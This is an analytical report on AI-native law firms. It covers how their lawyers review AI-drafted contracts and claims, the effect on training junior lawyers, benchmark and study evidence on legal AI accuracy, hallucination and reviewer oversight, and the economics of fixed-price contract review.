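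Omnilex's law firm gives individual lawyers a larger role than General Legal does. According to Omnilex, each matter has one named lawyer who sets the scope, challenges the AI's analysis and approves what the client receives. The client knows whom to call, but has to wait if that lawyer is unavailable. Under its published principles, the firm automates work only where it can maintain quality, and a lawyer directly handles ambiguous, strategic, sensitive or high-risk questions.

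One example is a Swiss pension fund that pays out around $550 million a year on invalidity claims, made by people who can no longer work because of illness or injury. Each claim comes with more than 1,000 pages of medical records and letters, and the fund had time to investigate only a small fraction of them in detail. Omnilex's software splits each file back into its original documents and compares them with the law and the fund's policies. It then builds a timeline, examines what caused the invalidity and whether the insurance covers it, and flags contradictions.

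According to Omnilex, lawyers review the claims that the software escalates and sign off every recommendation before it goes back to the fund. It isn't clear whether they also examine the claims that aren't escalated. If they don't, they are relying mostly on the software's reading of the file when they sign off those claims. Omnilex reports that the fund now rejects a couple of percent of the claims it used to pay, saving about $11 million a year, and describes these rejections as rightful. Each rejection leaves someone who says they are too ill to work without the money, and Omnilex doesn't say how many of these people appealed or won.

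Omnilex's lawyers never see much of the work that goes through its software. In the version for pension funds and insurers, the client's own staff use the software and pass only complex cases on to Omnilex. The company puts its total at over half a million cases a year and names four supervising lawyers on its website. Four lawyers working 250 days a year would each have to handle 500 cases a day. Even with ten times as many lawyers, each would have to handle 50 a day, so customers must be processing nearly all of these cases themselves, and Omnilex is still largely a software company.

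### Norm Law, Garfield, Moritz and Pierson Ferdinand

At Norm Law, the client's legal department emails an assignment straight to an AI agent (software that carries out a task on its own), which does the work first. A senior associate then reviews or improves the result and sends it either to the client or directly to the other side of the deal. A partner is responsible for the whole matter. Mike Schmidtberger, the firm's chairman, described these steps to Chambers, which publishes rankings of lawyers. Since the associate can send a document out directly, the partner evidently doesn't have to read everything the firm produces.

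Lawyers at Norm Law's software affiliate build the firm's AI agents, which do the first pass of the work themselves and learn from earlier matters. In *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, Norm founder John Nay contrasts them with "copilots", the assistants a lawyer consults while doing the work.

Garfield, a British firm for small claims and debt recovery, is the most automated of the six. A user uploads the documents, and the software drafts a letter demanding payment. Once the user approves the letter, it can go out at any hour. Users don't normally deal with a lawyer. Co-founder Philip Young reviews AI-generated content and takes over when something unusual comes up. This means only the user is certain to look at a letter before it goes out, and most users have no legal training.

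Moritz takes in work by email, through Slack or on its own platform. The firm says AI does roughly 80% of the work. Senior lawyers do the rest and are responsible for all of the advice, according to Borman in *Inside Moritz*.

Figures like that one are hard to compare. Moritz's 80% could refer to hours, tasks or the amount of text. Walker's 95% is the share of routine work that he thinks AI can automate, and Mohler was describing how many of the software's edits survive a lawyer's review. All three figures come from the firms themselves. Even a well-defined percentage would be a poor measure of the client's risk, because a draft that is 95% finished can still contain a clause that costs the client a fortune.

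At Pierson Ferdinand, AI does the work that associates would otherwise do. The firm now has about 300 partners, who use software from Harvey to write first drafts, summaries and timelines. Harvey's *10X Lawyers*, a promotional piece, describes a partner who used the product to go through the record of a 14-day trial, about 7,000 pages, in five hours. Harvey estimates that this saved 55 hours. At 1,400 pages an hour, the partner cannot have read the record and must have relied on the software to find what mattered. Harvey shows the source next to its summaries, so a partner can check that a witness quotation is genuine, but this doesn't help with testimony the software has left out.

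Another partner saved 100 to 150 hours on outlines for questioning a dozen witnesses. Joel Ferdinand, one of the founders, uploads a judge's past decisions and asks the software to react to an argument as that judge might.

Pierson Ferdinand is the weakest fit for the term "AI law firm". Mohler's test is whether a firm has built the whole process around AI or whether its lawyers run the process and use AI for parts of it. At Pierson Ferdinand, each partner decides whether and when to use Harvey, which is also true of many large firms. Pierson Ferdinand differs from them mainly in having no associates to hand the work to.

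### Chambers' four types

Chambers sorted these firms into four types in its July 2026 guide.

| Type | How it works | Chambers' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI law firm | Software produces routine work, lawyers oversee it, and clients pay per output | Garfield |
| Data-driven boutique | Software turns documents into structured data, and lawyers handle what needs judgment | Covenant |
| Senior-led fractional firm | A few experienced lawyers do everything with the help of AI tools | Three Points Law |
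| AI-powered partnership | A firm with the range of a large law firm but fewer layers of staff | Pierson Ferdinand, Norm Law |

Covenant works for investors in private markets. Its software answers about 150 questions about each investment document in a fixed format. The AI then runs a second round of checks, and when it flags a problem, a lawyer can open the document and decide. The client can take just the analysis or also hire Covenant's lawyers to negotiate the deal.

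Three Points Law acts as a part-time legal department for technology start-ups. Co-founder Simon Leaf thinks AI tools do 65–75% of a task, and that the rest takes context and nuance that the software misses. He says one of his lawyers can handle work that would take a team of three or four at a big firm.

Omnilex fits two of the types. Its work for the Swiss pension fund closely resembles Covenant's, because software turns many documents into structured facts and lawyers concentrate on what it flags. Its business law practice, where one named lawyer runs each matter with AI support, looks more like Three Points Law. General Legal is also hard to place. It produces and charges for contracts like a full AI law firm, but its clients talk to its lawyers on Slack, and some treat them as extra in-house lawyers. The types describe services better than they describe firms, since one firm can offer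 several.

Chambers defines the fourth type, AI-native firms, as using technology in place of associates, but Norm Law has kept its associates and Pierson Ferdinand has almost none. The two firms are grouped together mostly because they want the same clients.

The firms differ in how they handle a document in which the software finds nothing wrong, and the difference matters to clients. At General Legal, a lawyer still looks at it. At Covenant, possibly nobody does, and Omnilex's pension cases probably fall somewhere in between. Having lawyers read only what the software flags is far cheaper, and it may be the only way to get through 1,000 pages per claim, but the client then depends on the software to flag every problem.

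### Work that suits the method

Most AI law firms started with contracts that companies sign often. General Legal handles master services agreements, non-disclosure agreements, data-processing terms, vendor agreements and terms of service. Mohler calls these "run-the-company deals", as opposed to "bet-the-company" ones. Moritz handles similar contracts, as well as employment documents and financings.

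Such contracts suit the method for several reasons. Similar clauses recur, so the software can compare a new draft with what the client accepted before. An experienced lawyer knows what an ordinary MSA should contain and can quickly see where this one differs. Mistakes usually do little harm, although an unlimited liability clause in an otherwise routine contract can still ruin a small company. Clients also care about speed, because a sales contract waiting for a lawyer's review delays revenue. Irene Liu, a former general counsel, made the point about speed to a founder of Crosby, another AI law firm that focuses on commercial contracts, in Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*.

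The method also suits reviewing huge numbers of similar files. The Swiss fund had considered using outside lawyers for its claims, but they would have needed dozens of hours and cost thousands of dollars per claim. Software made it possible to examine claims that would otherwise have gone through almost unread.

The method works less well when the documents lack important facts. In a contested takeover, a lawyer may need to judge whether the other side is bluffing or how a regulator will react to a new kind of deal, and earlier contracts can't settle those questions. Schmidtberger concedes that Norm Law "can't do everything" and expects it to coexist comfortably with large law firms. General Legal advises only on American law, and in March it was still referring some corporate and employment work to other firms.

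These firms are quickly expanding the range of work they take on, though. By March General Legal had handled a few purchases of very small companies' assets, charging more than its usual price, and within months it opened a practice for venture financings. Norm Law's choice of partners shows that it also intends to go beyond routine contracts.

Some legal work is simple enough for an AI law firm but brings in few clients. Stephen Candelmo, a lawyer with 29 years' experience, founded Paralex to serve small businesses at a tenth of the normal cost. AI handles the intake and first drafts, and a lawyer handles the judgment. Demand was lower than he had hoped. He told Runyon (2026), in *Lessons learned from an AI-first law firm*, that many owners don't want a lawyer at any price, and that others take a free contract from ChatGPT or Claude and feel "maybe it's just good enough". An AI law firm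 needs work that is routine enough for software but important enough for the client to pay for a lawyer's approval, and the smallest businesses may not have much of it.

### Why the firms hire experienced lawyers

For General Legal, Mohler looks for associates in their fifth to eighth year at a large firm, or people with at least ten years in a company's legal department. He counts a year at a large firm as roughly two in-house years, because of the hours and the range of work. A job advertisement in Y Combinator's *General Legal* lists a minimum of six years' experience and a salary of $180,000 to $250,000. Mohler also said, "We hire only partners", by which he meant people who can run their own work and give the final approval, even if they have never been a partner anywhere.

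An AI law firm may still need senior lawyers even if AI does most of the work, because checking a draft can take more skill than writing one. A junior lawyer who drafts a liability clause works from a template and learns along the way, and someone senior corrects the result. A reviewer has to notice when a clause is missing, even though nothing on the page shows the omission. Reviewers at General Legal also work fast. Each handles 300 to 600 contracts a year, and Mohler expects that to grow to several thousand.

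Other firms have drawn similar conclusions. Moritz employs only senior lawyers. At Paralex, Candelmo found that the people who do well are what he calls technicians, who enjoy handling a lot of work and don't mind having no lasting relationship with the client. He says they are comfortable with gig work. A partner at Goodwin, by contrast, is paid largely for knowing the client.

Norm Law kept associates because partners are expensive. Schmidtberger compares having partners do every task to hunting ducks with an elephant gun. There are also few partners, so if each draft had to wait for one, the time saved by the AI would be lost. However, the associates he described to Chambers are senior, so a recent law graduate would have as much trouble getting hired for that work at Norm Law as at General Legal.

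### Who trains the next reviewers

Every firm that hires this way depends on judgment its lawyers acquired elsewhere, usually at large law firms. Juniors there draft, make mistakes and get corrected while clients pay for their hours. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior work has always served both billing and training. If AI does that work, juniors have no work left to train on.

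Michael Pierson told City AM, in *Fully remote with no associates*, that his firm can offer experienced lawyers "without having to train the associates on our clients' pound". Part of an AI law firm's price advantage therefore comes from leaving the cost of training to someone else, rather than from AI.

Companies' legal departments have also hired lawyers trained by law firms for decades, and the profession has coped. But legal departments also sent those firms work that juniors learned on. An AI law firm that wins a large firm's routine contracts takes away work that juniors would have learned on, then hires associates who trained on earlier contracts. AI law firms are still much too small for this to matter, but it would matter if General Legal came anywhere near the 30–50% of its markets that Mohler is aiming for.

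Large firms may be shrinking the supply more than AI law firms are. A 2025 report on the legal market, cited by Axios, found that some had slowed associate hiring or cut the summer programmes through which they recruit students. Large firms are automating the same junior tasks, and they employ far more juniors than any AI law firm does.

Defenders of the new model cite, among other things, Pierson Ferdinand's junior partner programme, in which about a dozen lawyers, or about 4% of the firm, shadow senior colleagues and learn to manage cases and clients. But the programme takes people in their fifth year, after another firm has taught them to draft. City AM also found a couple of associates in the London office, so "no associates" is strictly true only of the United States.

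Candelmo worries most that a junior at an AI law firm will read output that looks complete, trust it and move on, with nobody there to point out what is missing. His remedy is a second AI tool that does the senior lawyer's job of marking gaps in the draft and explaining why they matter. Such a tool could give more feedback than a busy partner does. But it might miss the same things as the first tool, and the junior would then learn to miss them too.

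Bridget McCormack replies that the old system was never as good as people remember. In the American Arbitration Association's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet and the Future of Junior Lawyers*, she argues that learning by doing isn't automatic. She is surely right, since a junior who spends a year labelling documents without any comments from the partner may learn very little. But this is a reason to teach juniors better, which a firm that employs no juniors cannot do.

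Large firms are working hardest on new kinds of training. Ropes & Gray lets junior lawyers spend a fifth of their billable time experimenting with AI and counts those hours towards their targets, according to LawFuel's *Why This Big Law Firm Is Paying Junior Lawyers to Experiment*. At Blank Rome, an American firm with 800 lawyers, associates practise courtroom skills against AI. Its chief operating officer, Shonette Gaston, says in Harvey's *Developing Lawyers, Not Replacing Them*, "Do away with junior associates and you have no partners eventually". Harvey, which sells to both Blank Rome and Pierson Ferdinand and has no reason to take a side, also published Pierson Ferdinand's account of having no junior training "by design".

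AI might also improve so fast that the shortage never matters. If Mohler is right about where the technology is heading, a few experienced reviewers could soon do the work of many, and the profession would need fewer new ones. Tiffany Tucker, also of the University of Houston, expects AI to create new legal jobs for graduates who know how to use it. Both could be right, but as long as firms promise that a lawyer checks every document, they will need lawyers who can tell when the software is wrong.

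Any shortage will take a few years to show. The associates General Legal was hiring in early 2026 started work between about 2018 and 2021, when juniors still wrote most first drafts themselves. Large firms began testing tools like Harvey in 2023. Lawyers who started that autumn will reach their fifth year in 2027 and will be the first candidates to have had such software throughout their careers.

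## How accurate AI drafts are, and what lawyers' review catches

A lawyer checks an AI law firm's draft before the client receives it, so the errors that matter to the client are the ones the lawyer misses. Researchers have often tested unreviewed AI drafts and have run several trials of people doing legal work with AI, but they have rarely counted the errors that reviewers miss. Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI law firm's finished work.

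### Most drafts are nearly right

Harvey, the legal software company, wrote 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law to test AI agents. In a published sample task, the agent must read the contracts of a company for sale, find the clauses that a change of owner would affect, and write a report for the deal team. Each task has a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if its document meets all of them.

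Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in November 2026 on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, one of two leaderboards for these tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because missing a single criterion fails the whole task. A model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 criteria would meet them all about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27).

The other leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also gives no credit for a document that contains a seriously misleading invention. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led in early December, passing 20.8% of tasks and meeting 94.4% of criteria. The two companies use different software and different AI models as judges, so their scores aren't comparable.

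*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best score on Harvey's tasks rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. When Artificial Analysis published *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) in July, 13 of the 28 models tested had not passed any task.

A draft that fails may still be very useful, because a lawyer who notices the missing point may need only a minute to add it. Neither leaderboard gives a score for human lawyers, so it isn't known how often a good associate would pass.

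Legal research shows the same gap between partial and complete answers. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, for which practising lawyers wrote the questions and marking criteria, Claude Opus 5 could search case law and the web. In August 2026 it scored 90.6% with partial credit but got only 55.3% of the questions completely right. Every model did worse, by an average of 11 percentage points, on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. Opus 5's results also varied by field of law. It got 77% of the health questions completely right but only 41% of the family law questions.

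The AI answers were also long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,300 words per answer, while the reference answers written by the lawyers averaged 536. A reviewer checking for a missing element therefore has to read about four times as much text.

### AI against lawyers

Two reports by Vals AI compared AI with lawyers. In the first, from February 2025, lawyers scored 70.1% on research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Oliver, the only AI tool to attempt that task, scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

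The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, came out in October 2025. It tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. A group of lawyers answered the same questions using traditional research. Accuracy made up half of the score. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the AI products scored higher than the lawyers and finished within four points of each other.

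Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) added that at least one major vendor took part and then refused to have its results published. Vendors who can withdraw after seeing their scores will tend to withdraw bad ones, so the published products may look better than the overall market. Such withdrawals don't explain ChatGPT's result, and models have improved a great deal since.

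### Models give in too easily in negotiations

The test closest to the daily work of firms like General Legal comes from a competitor, Crosby, an AI law firm for commercial contracts. Crosby built it with micro1, which produces tests for AI models. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) announced it in June.

micro1 describes three simulated negotiations between a small software company and much larger customers. Each is over a master services agreement or similar contract and runs for four turns. Lawyers negotiated first and wrote down which changes mattered most and why. The models then took over at various points, and a panel of three AI judges marked their edits against the lawyers' criteria.

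GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%. It scored 30.3% on the opening turn, when it had to decide for itself what to change, and between 55% and 59% on later turns. The lawyers agreed more about what mattered on the opening turn than on any later turn, so differences in taste don't easily explain the low score.

All the models tended to accept the other side's changes. They met 80–99% of the criteria when they should have accepted a change, but only 6–50% when they should have rejected one. In the retailer's contract described earlier, this tendency could leave a small software company with unlimited liability. A hurried reviewer might miss the problem because the draft would contain no invented law or clumsy wording.

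The models also made longer edits than lawyers did, with averages ranging from 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for lawyers. Replacing a whole paragraph to change one phrase gives both the reviewer and the other side more to read.

These results probably understate what an AI law firm's software can do. Crosby and micro1 tested general models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. They gave each model a scenario and a list of the client's positions, but General Legal's software also has the client's earlier deals and notes from a call. A negotiation usually has more than one good move, so a model can also miss a criterion without making a mistake. Still, the main weakness they found was in deciding what to fight for, and AI law firms say they keep lawyers for that work.

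### Invented cases

The best-known failure of legal AI is citing court cases that don't exist. Tools that search legal sources before answering were supposed to prevent this, but Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article that leading research tools still gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Those figures are for an earlier generation of tools.

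The best current models rarely make things up when they work from documents. On Harvey's tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 0.03 serious inventions per task for Astra for Law 6.2, or about one in every 30 to 40 tasks. Other models do this much more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the tasks' criteria, more than Astra for Law, but made 1.68 serious inventions per task. A firm that chose its model by how complete the drafts looked could pick one that makes things up in most of them.

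Citing law from memory is riskier. A citation includes names, a court, a year and a page, and a model without that information can still write a citation that looks right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how models respond when they lack the answer, using questions from law and several other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer.

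In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 4% of the test questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. At those rates, if a lawyer asked each model 100 questions about case law that it couldn't answer correctly, Argon would give 4 wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra would give 59. The rates cover all the subjects in the test, so the figures for law alone may differ.

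Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most reliable models on Harvey's tasks, with 0.03 to 0.06 serious fabrications per task, depending on its effort level. The same model can be reliable when it works from a contract it has been given but make mistakes when it cites cases from memory. So how an AI law firm sets up its software may matter as much as which model it buys. If the software looks up every authority and shows the source, the reviewer can check a citation in seconds.

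### What the count of court cases can show

*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions in which a party relied on content that AI had invented. Each entry records details such as who used the AI, which tool they used and what penalty followed. The list had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026).

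That is 19 times as many in 17 months, but AI didn't necessarily become less reliable. Far more people were using it, judges had learned to look for fake citations, and more people were going to court without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues found that someone represented themselves in 16.8% of US federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, leaving out prisoners' petitions. The share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count, even for court work.

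Charlotin's list shows almost nothing about mistakes in contracts. In court, an opponent has every reason to look up each case cited, and the judge's decision is usually public. A contract is private and seldom cites cases. Its typical faults are a missing clause or a bad concession, which may do no harm unless the two companies have a dispute. An AI law firm that works only on contracts could therefore make many mistakes without appearing on the list.

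### People work faster and better with AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to work on six legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (a model that reasons before answering) or with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves sources before answering). The study included 127 students, according to Werner's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025). Productivity rose by 50–130% in five of the six tasks, and the quality of the work also improved.

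Students with Vincent AI had about as many fabrications in their work as students without AI, while those with o1-preview had more, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). Two law firms helped pay for the trial, and the makers of the tools provided free access but no money.

Schwarcz then tested whether AI weakens lawyers' own thinking. He told the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he had always considered this the biggest risk. He and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published the results in April 2026, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes them. About 100 students in two groups wrote a memo summarising a legal rule from five sources, and only one group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups then answered questions and wrote a second memo without AI. Everyone then had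 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who had used AI from the start wrote better first memos in less time. They also did better on the second memo, which they wrote without AI, so using it earlier had not stopped them from learning the rule. But the hurried revision at the end made many memos slightly worse. It tended to improve weak students' work and worsen strong students' work.

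At AI law firms the order is reversed, with the software drafting and a lawyer revising, and the trial gives some support for starting with AI. Its effect on strong students is less encouraging for these firms, because they hire experienced lawyers, who may have less to gain from an AI draft. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by an author of the first trial, reports that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, though newer evidence favours AI. Neither trial tested experienced lawyers like General Legal's reviewers.

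### What gets past a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly checking it. It does the most damage when someone accepts a wrong answer they would have got right alone. The best test of it in legal review is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit, so the court has to find any faults in the creditor's papers itself.

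After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. They decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. The study compared students who worked alone with students who saw an AI tool's recommendations with links to the relevant passages. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

Students with the tool were 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each requirement.

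| What had to be checked | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
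| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right 88% of the time, the tool alone 93% and the students with the tool 94%, so most of the gain came from the tool. Out of 100 decisions, the tool would get about seven wrong, and about six would be wrong after the students' review. Worledge and colleagues found that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. If so, the students must also have overruled it several times when it was right.

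The review still mattered for serious faults. Each group had 73 defects to find, counting each level of seriousness separately. The students alone missed 16 and the students with the tool missed 8. Of the 11 defects that should have stopped a judgment, the students alone missed 3 and those with the tool missed 2. These numbers are small, but some bad cases got through even when people had AI, a checklist and plenty of time.

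The real court's lawyers had less time, about four minutes per case, and a case file averages about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, and the court had granted all six. Those lawyers had no AI tool, so this is weak evidence about how well AI-assisted review works at that speed. But it is a reason for caution about JP Mohler's plan for reviews that take only a few minutes.

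Contracts may also be harder to review than these cases. The students gained most where they could compare a recommendation with a quotation from the file. With or without the tool, they missed three of six defects in the chain of owners, which required more reasoning. When software omits a needed clause from a contract, it has no passage to quote.

The way the software presents its advice can help lawyers catch its mistakes. Earlier studies cited by Worledge and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they can check makes them less likely to. In the notes that General Legal's software writes for its lawyers, a quotation from the client's last three contracts would be easier to check than a convincing explanation.

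### The Swiss pension fund's $11 million

Omnilex makes the most specific claim about results of any of these firms, a yearly saving for a Swiss pension fund client. It says the numbers in its customer stories are "as the client reports them". It also says it names its clients, but it doesn't name this one. It doesn't describe a method or period of comparison, or any outside check.

Eleven million dollars is exactly 2% of the $550 million the fund pays out each year. The fund may have added up the rejected claims, or someone may have multiplied the total by a rough percentage. Some saving is plausible either way, given how few claims the fund could examine closely before.

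The figure measures money saved, and a wrongful rejection saves as much as a rightful one. Omnilex gives no error rate or count of wrongful rejections. If the software rejected more valid claims, the reported saving would go up.

When few claims are unfounded, even an accurate review can wrongly reject many valid ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 10,000 claims are unfounded. A review that catches 90% of them rejects 180. If it also rejects 1% of the 9,800 valid claims, that adds 98 wrongful rejections. Of the 278 rejections, 35% would be wrong, although the review decided almost 99% of all claims correctly.

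In the Stanford trial, students with the tool correctly rejected nine case reviews for the most serious kind of defect, but they also rejected about 17 that had no such defect. As beginners, they could be expected to do worse than Omnilex's lawyers. But a wrongful rejection in Switzerland could deny an income to someone who is too ill to work, while in Los Angeles it meant that a debt company had to wait or try again.

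Independent doctors and lawyers could settle whether the fund decides claims better by re-examining a random sample of rejected claims without knowing what the software had recommended. They would also need a sample of paid claims, to find out how many unfounded ones still get through. Until someone does this, the $11 million is evidence only that the fund pays less.

### AI law firms do not publish error rates

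No AI law firm appears to have published an error rate for work its lawyers have approved. Crosby has come closest by helping to build a public test, but the scores are for other companies' models, without review by Crosby's lawyers. Mohler said a General Legal lawyer might change a quarter or half of the software's edits, but that doesn't show how much the lawyer misses.

Large law firms don't publish error rates either, so a client can't tell whether an AI law firm is more or less careful than the firm it would replace. A fair comparison would have outside lawyers look for serious mistakes in finished contracts from both kinds of firm, without knowing which firm wrote each one.

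General Legal handles more than enough contracts for such a test. If the outside lawyers checked 200 chosen at random and found no serious mistakes, the share of all its contracts with a serious mistake would very probably be below 1.5%, or one in 67. But a firm has little reason to be the first to publish its error rate, because even a good rate such as 1% would look bad beside competitors that publish nothing.

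## How a fixed price is set and who carries the risk

Several AI law firms publish their prices, although clients can't compare the firms by error rate. General Legal has also disclosed how long its lawyers take and how much profit it makes on a contract, so anyone can check whether its figures are consistent.

### General Legal's $500 contract

General Legal charges $500 to review and negotiate an existing contract of 4 to 50 pages, according to the rate card in G2's *General Legal Reviews*. An ordinary master services agreement (MSA) falls in that range, as does the 30-page customer agreement used as an example in General Legal's launch post. Contracts of up to 3 pages cost $250, and those over 50 pages cost $10 a page, so a 100-page MSA would cost $1,000. Custom drafting costs $2,000. The $500 covers every round of changes until signature, with "no surprise fees, and no minimums", according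 to the firm's FAQ, which Artificial Lawyer reprinted.

A firm's margin is the share of the price it keeps after paying its costs:

margin = (price − lawyer hours × cost per hour − other costs) ÷ price

JP Mohler told Artificial Lawyer in March 2026 that an MSA takes General Legal's lawyers about 2.2 hours, including all rounds of negotiation and an occasional call with the other side. He put the margin at 40–50% per contract. At 40%, the firm spends $300 on a $500 contract and keeps $200. If lawyers' time were the only cost, it could cost at most $136 an hour ($300 ÷ 2.2), or $114 at a 50% margin.

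Software and other costs lower that limit. If they came to $60 per contract, for example, a 40% margin would leave $109 for each lawyer hour. Mohler didn't say which costs he counts. A margin "per contract" may well exclude what the firm pays the engineers who build the software and the people who find clients, in which case the firm's overall margin is much lower.

Mohler also said that an MSA takes 8 to 10 hours at a mid-sized or large law firm. Cutting that to 2.2 hours is a reduction of 73–78%, slightly less than the "about 80%" he claimed. More importantly, the contracts being compared may not be similar. General Legal began with start-ups, and large firms probably see more MSAs that both sides fight over, so some of the difference could come from easier work.

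The difference in price is larger still. General Legal's launch post says start-ups' usual law firms charge $500 to $2,000 an hour. At those rates, 8 to 10 hours would cost $4,000 to $20,000. In LawFuel's *Law Firm Startup Falcon Raises Money To ‘Bury the Billable Hour’* (2026), Amaury Gérard, chief executive of the Belgian AI law firm Falcon, complains of paying €4,000 for a contract, about the low end of that range, and waiting three weeks for it.

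### What a slow contract costs the firm

At $136 an hour, General Legal breaks even on a $500 contract when the lawyer spends about 3.7 hours on it. The table shows the results when the work takes less or more time, still assuming that lawyers' time is the only cost.

| Lawyer's time | Cost | Profit on a $500 contract |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | $91 | $409 |
| 2.2 hours | $300 | $200 |
| About 3.7 hours | $500 | $0 |
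| 8 hours | $1,091 | –$591 |

Suppose a normal MSA takes 2.2 hours and a bad one takes 8, perhaps because the other side rejects every change. Three normal contracts earn $600 in total and the bad one loses $591, so one bad contract in four removes almost all the profit.

General Legal may be at less risk than this suggests. Mohler seems to have meant 2.2 hours as an average over all MSAs, which would already include the slow ones. If one contract in ten took 8 hours, the other nine would have to average less than 1.6 hours to produce that figure.

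Under hourly billing, the client pays the extra cost when a contract takes more work than expected. A start-up that signs a handful of contracts a year can't spread that cost, while a firm that sells 4,000 contracts a year at $500 each, for $2 million in revenue, can easily absorb a $591 loss on one of them. Moving the risk to the firm therefore makes sense for both sides, much as insurance does. But a large number of contracts only evens out bad luck. If the firm has set its price too low because it underestimated the average cost of a contract, selling more contracts increases its losses.

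Crosby, the AI law firm that helped build the negotiation test, "lost a lot of money" before it got the pricing right, its chief executive, Ryan Daniels, told Stanford Law School. Crosby charges $400 for each contract review and has a median turnaround of 58 minutes, according to *A Blueprint for the AI Law Firm*, a blog post by the software vendor PointOne.

Higher AI costs could also reduce a firm's profit on a fixed price. *$117 for a contract review. Attorney included*, a June 2026 newsletter from The Small Firm Brief, warned that AI companies had been selling below cost and were beginning to stop. It said Anthropic had ended subsidised prices for business accounts in April. An extra $50 of AI costs per contract would take 10 percentage points off the margin at a price of $500, and about 50 points at a price of around $100.

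### How many contracts each lawyer has to handle

Mohler puts each lawyer's workload at 300 to 600 contracts a year. At $500 each, those contracts bring in $150,000 to $300,000, or less if many are short agreements at $250. A lawyer who handles 300 contracts brings in less than the bottom of the firm's advertised salary range of $180,000 to $250,000.

If a lawyer on the lowest salary handles 600 contracts a year, the firm keeps $120,000 of the $300,000 in revenue after paying that salary, or 40%. A lawyer on $250,000 would have to handle 833 contracts a year to leave the same margin. Health insurance, payroll taxes and software would raise the number of contracts needed in both cases.

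At 2.2 hours each, 600 MSAs take 1,320 hours, a comfortable year by large-firm standards, and 300 take 660. The firm pays the salary either way, so at 300 MSAs the lowest salary comes to $273 per hour of contract work, or $600 per MSA, which is more than the client pays. Mohler's 40–50% is plausible if he counts only the time lawyers spend on contracts. It can't hold for the whole firm unless most of the lawyers work near the top of his range or the average price is well above $500.

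General Legal's revenue of $2 million a year comes to about $143,000 for each of its 14 full-time lawyers. That is less than even the lowest salary, so investors were probably paying part of the wages. New firms often hire before they have the work, and General Legal had raised $11.5 million. Mohler's target for spring 2027 was $10 million in yearly revenue with 30 or 40 lawyers, or $250,000 to $333,000 per lawyer. At that level, the advertised salaries and the claimed margin start to become compatible.

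To reach $10 million, the firm would need 20,000 contracts at $500 each. In March, it had about 115 clients and revenue running at $1 million a year, or about $8,700 per client. At that rate, it would need about 1,150 clients. A low price may not be enough to attract them, as Stephen Candelmo found at Paralex. He told Runyon that price is less of the problem than suggested by the often-cited figure that 60% of small businesses never use a lawyer because of cost.

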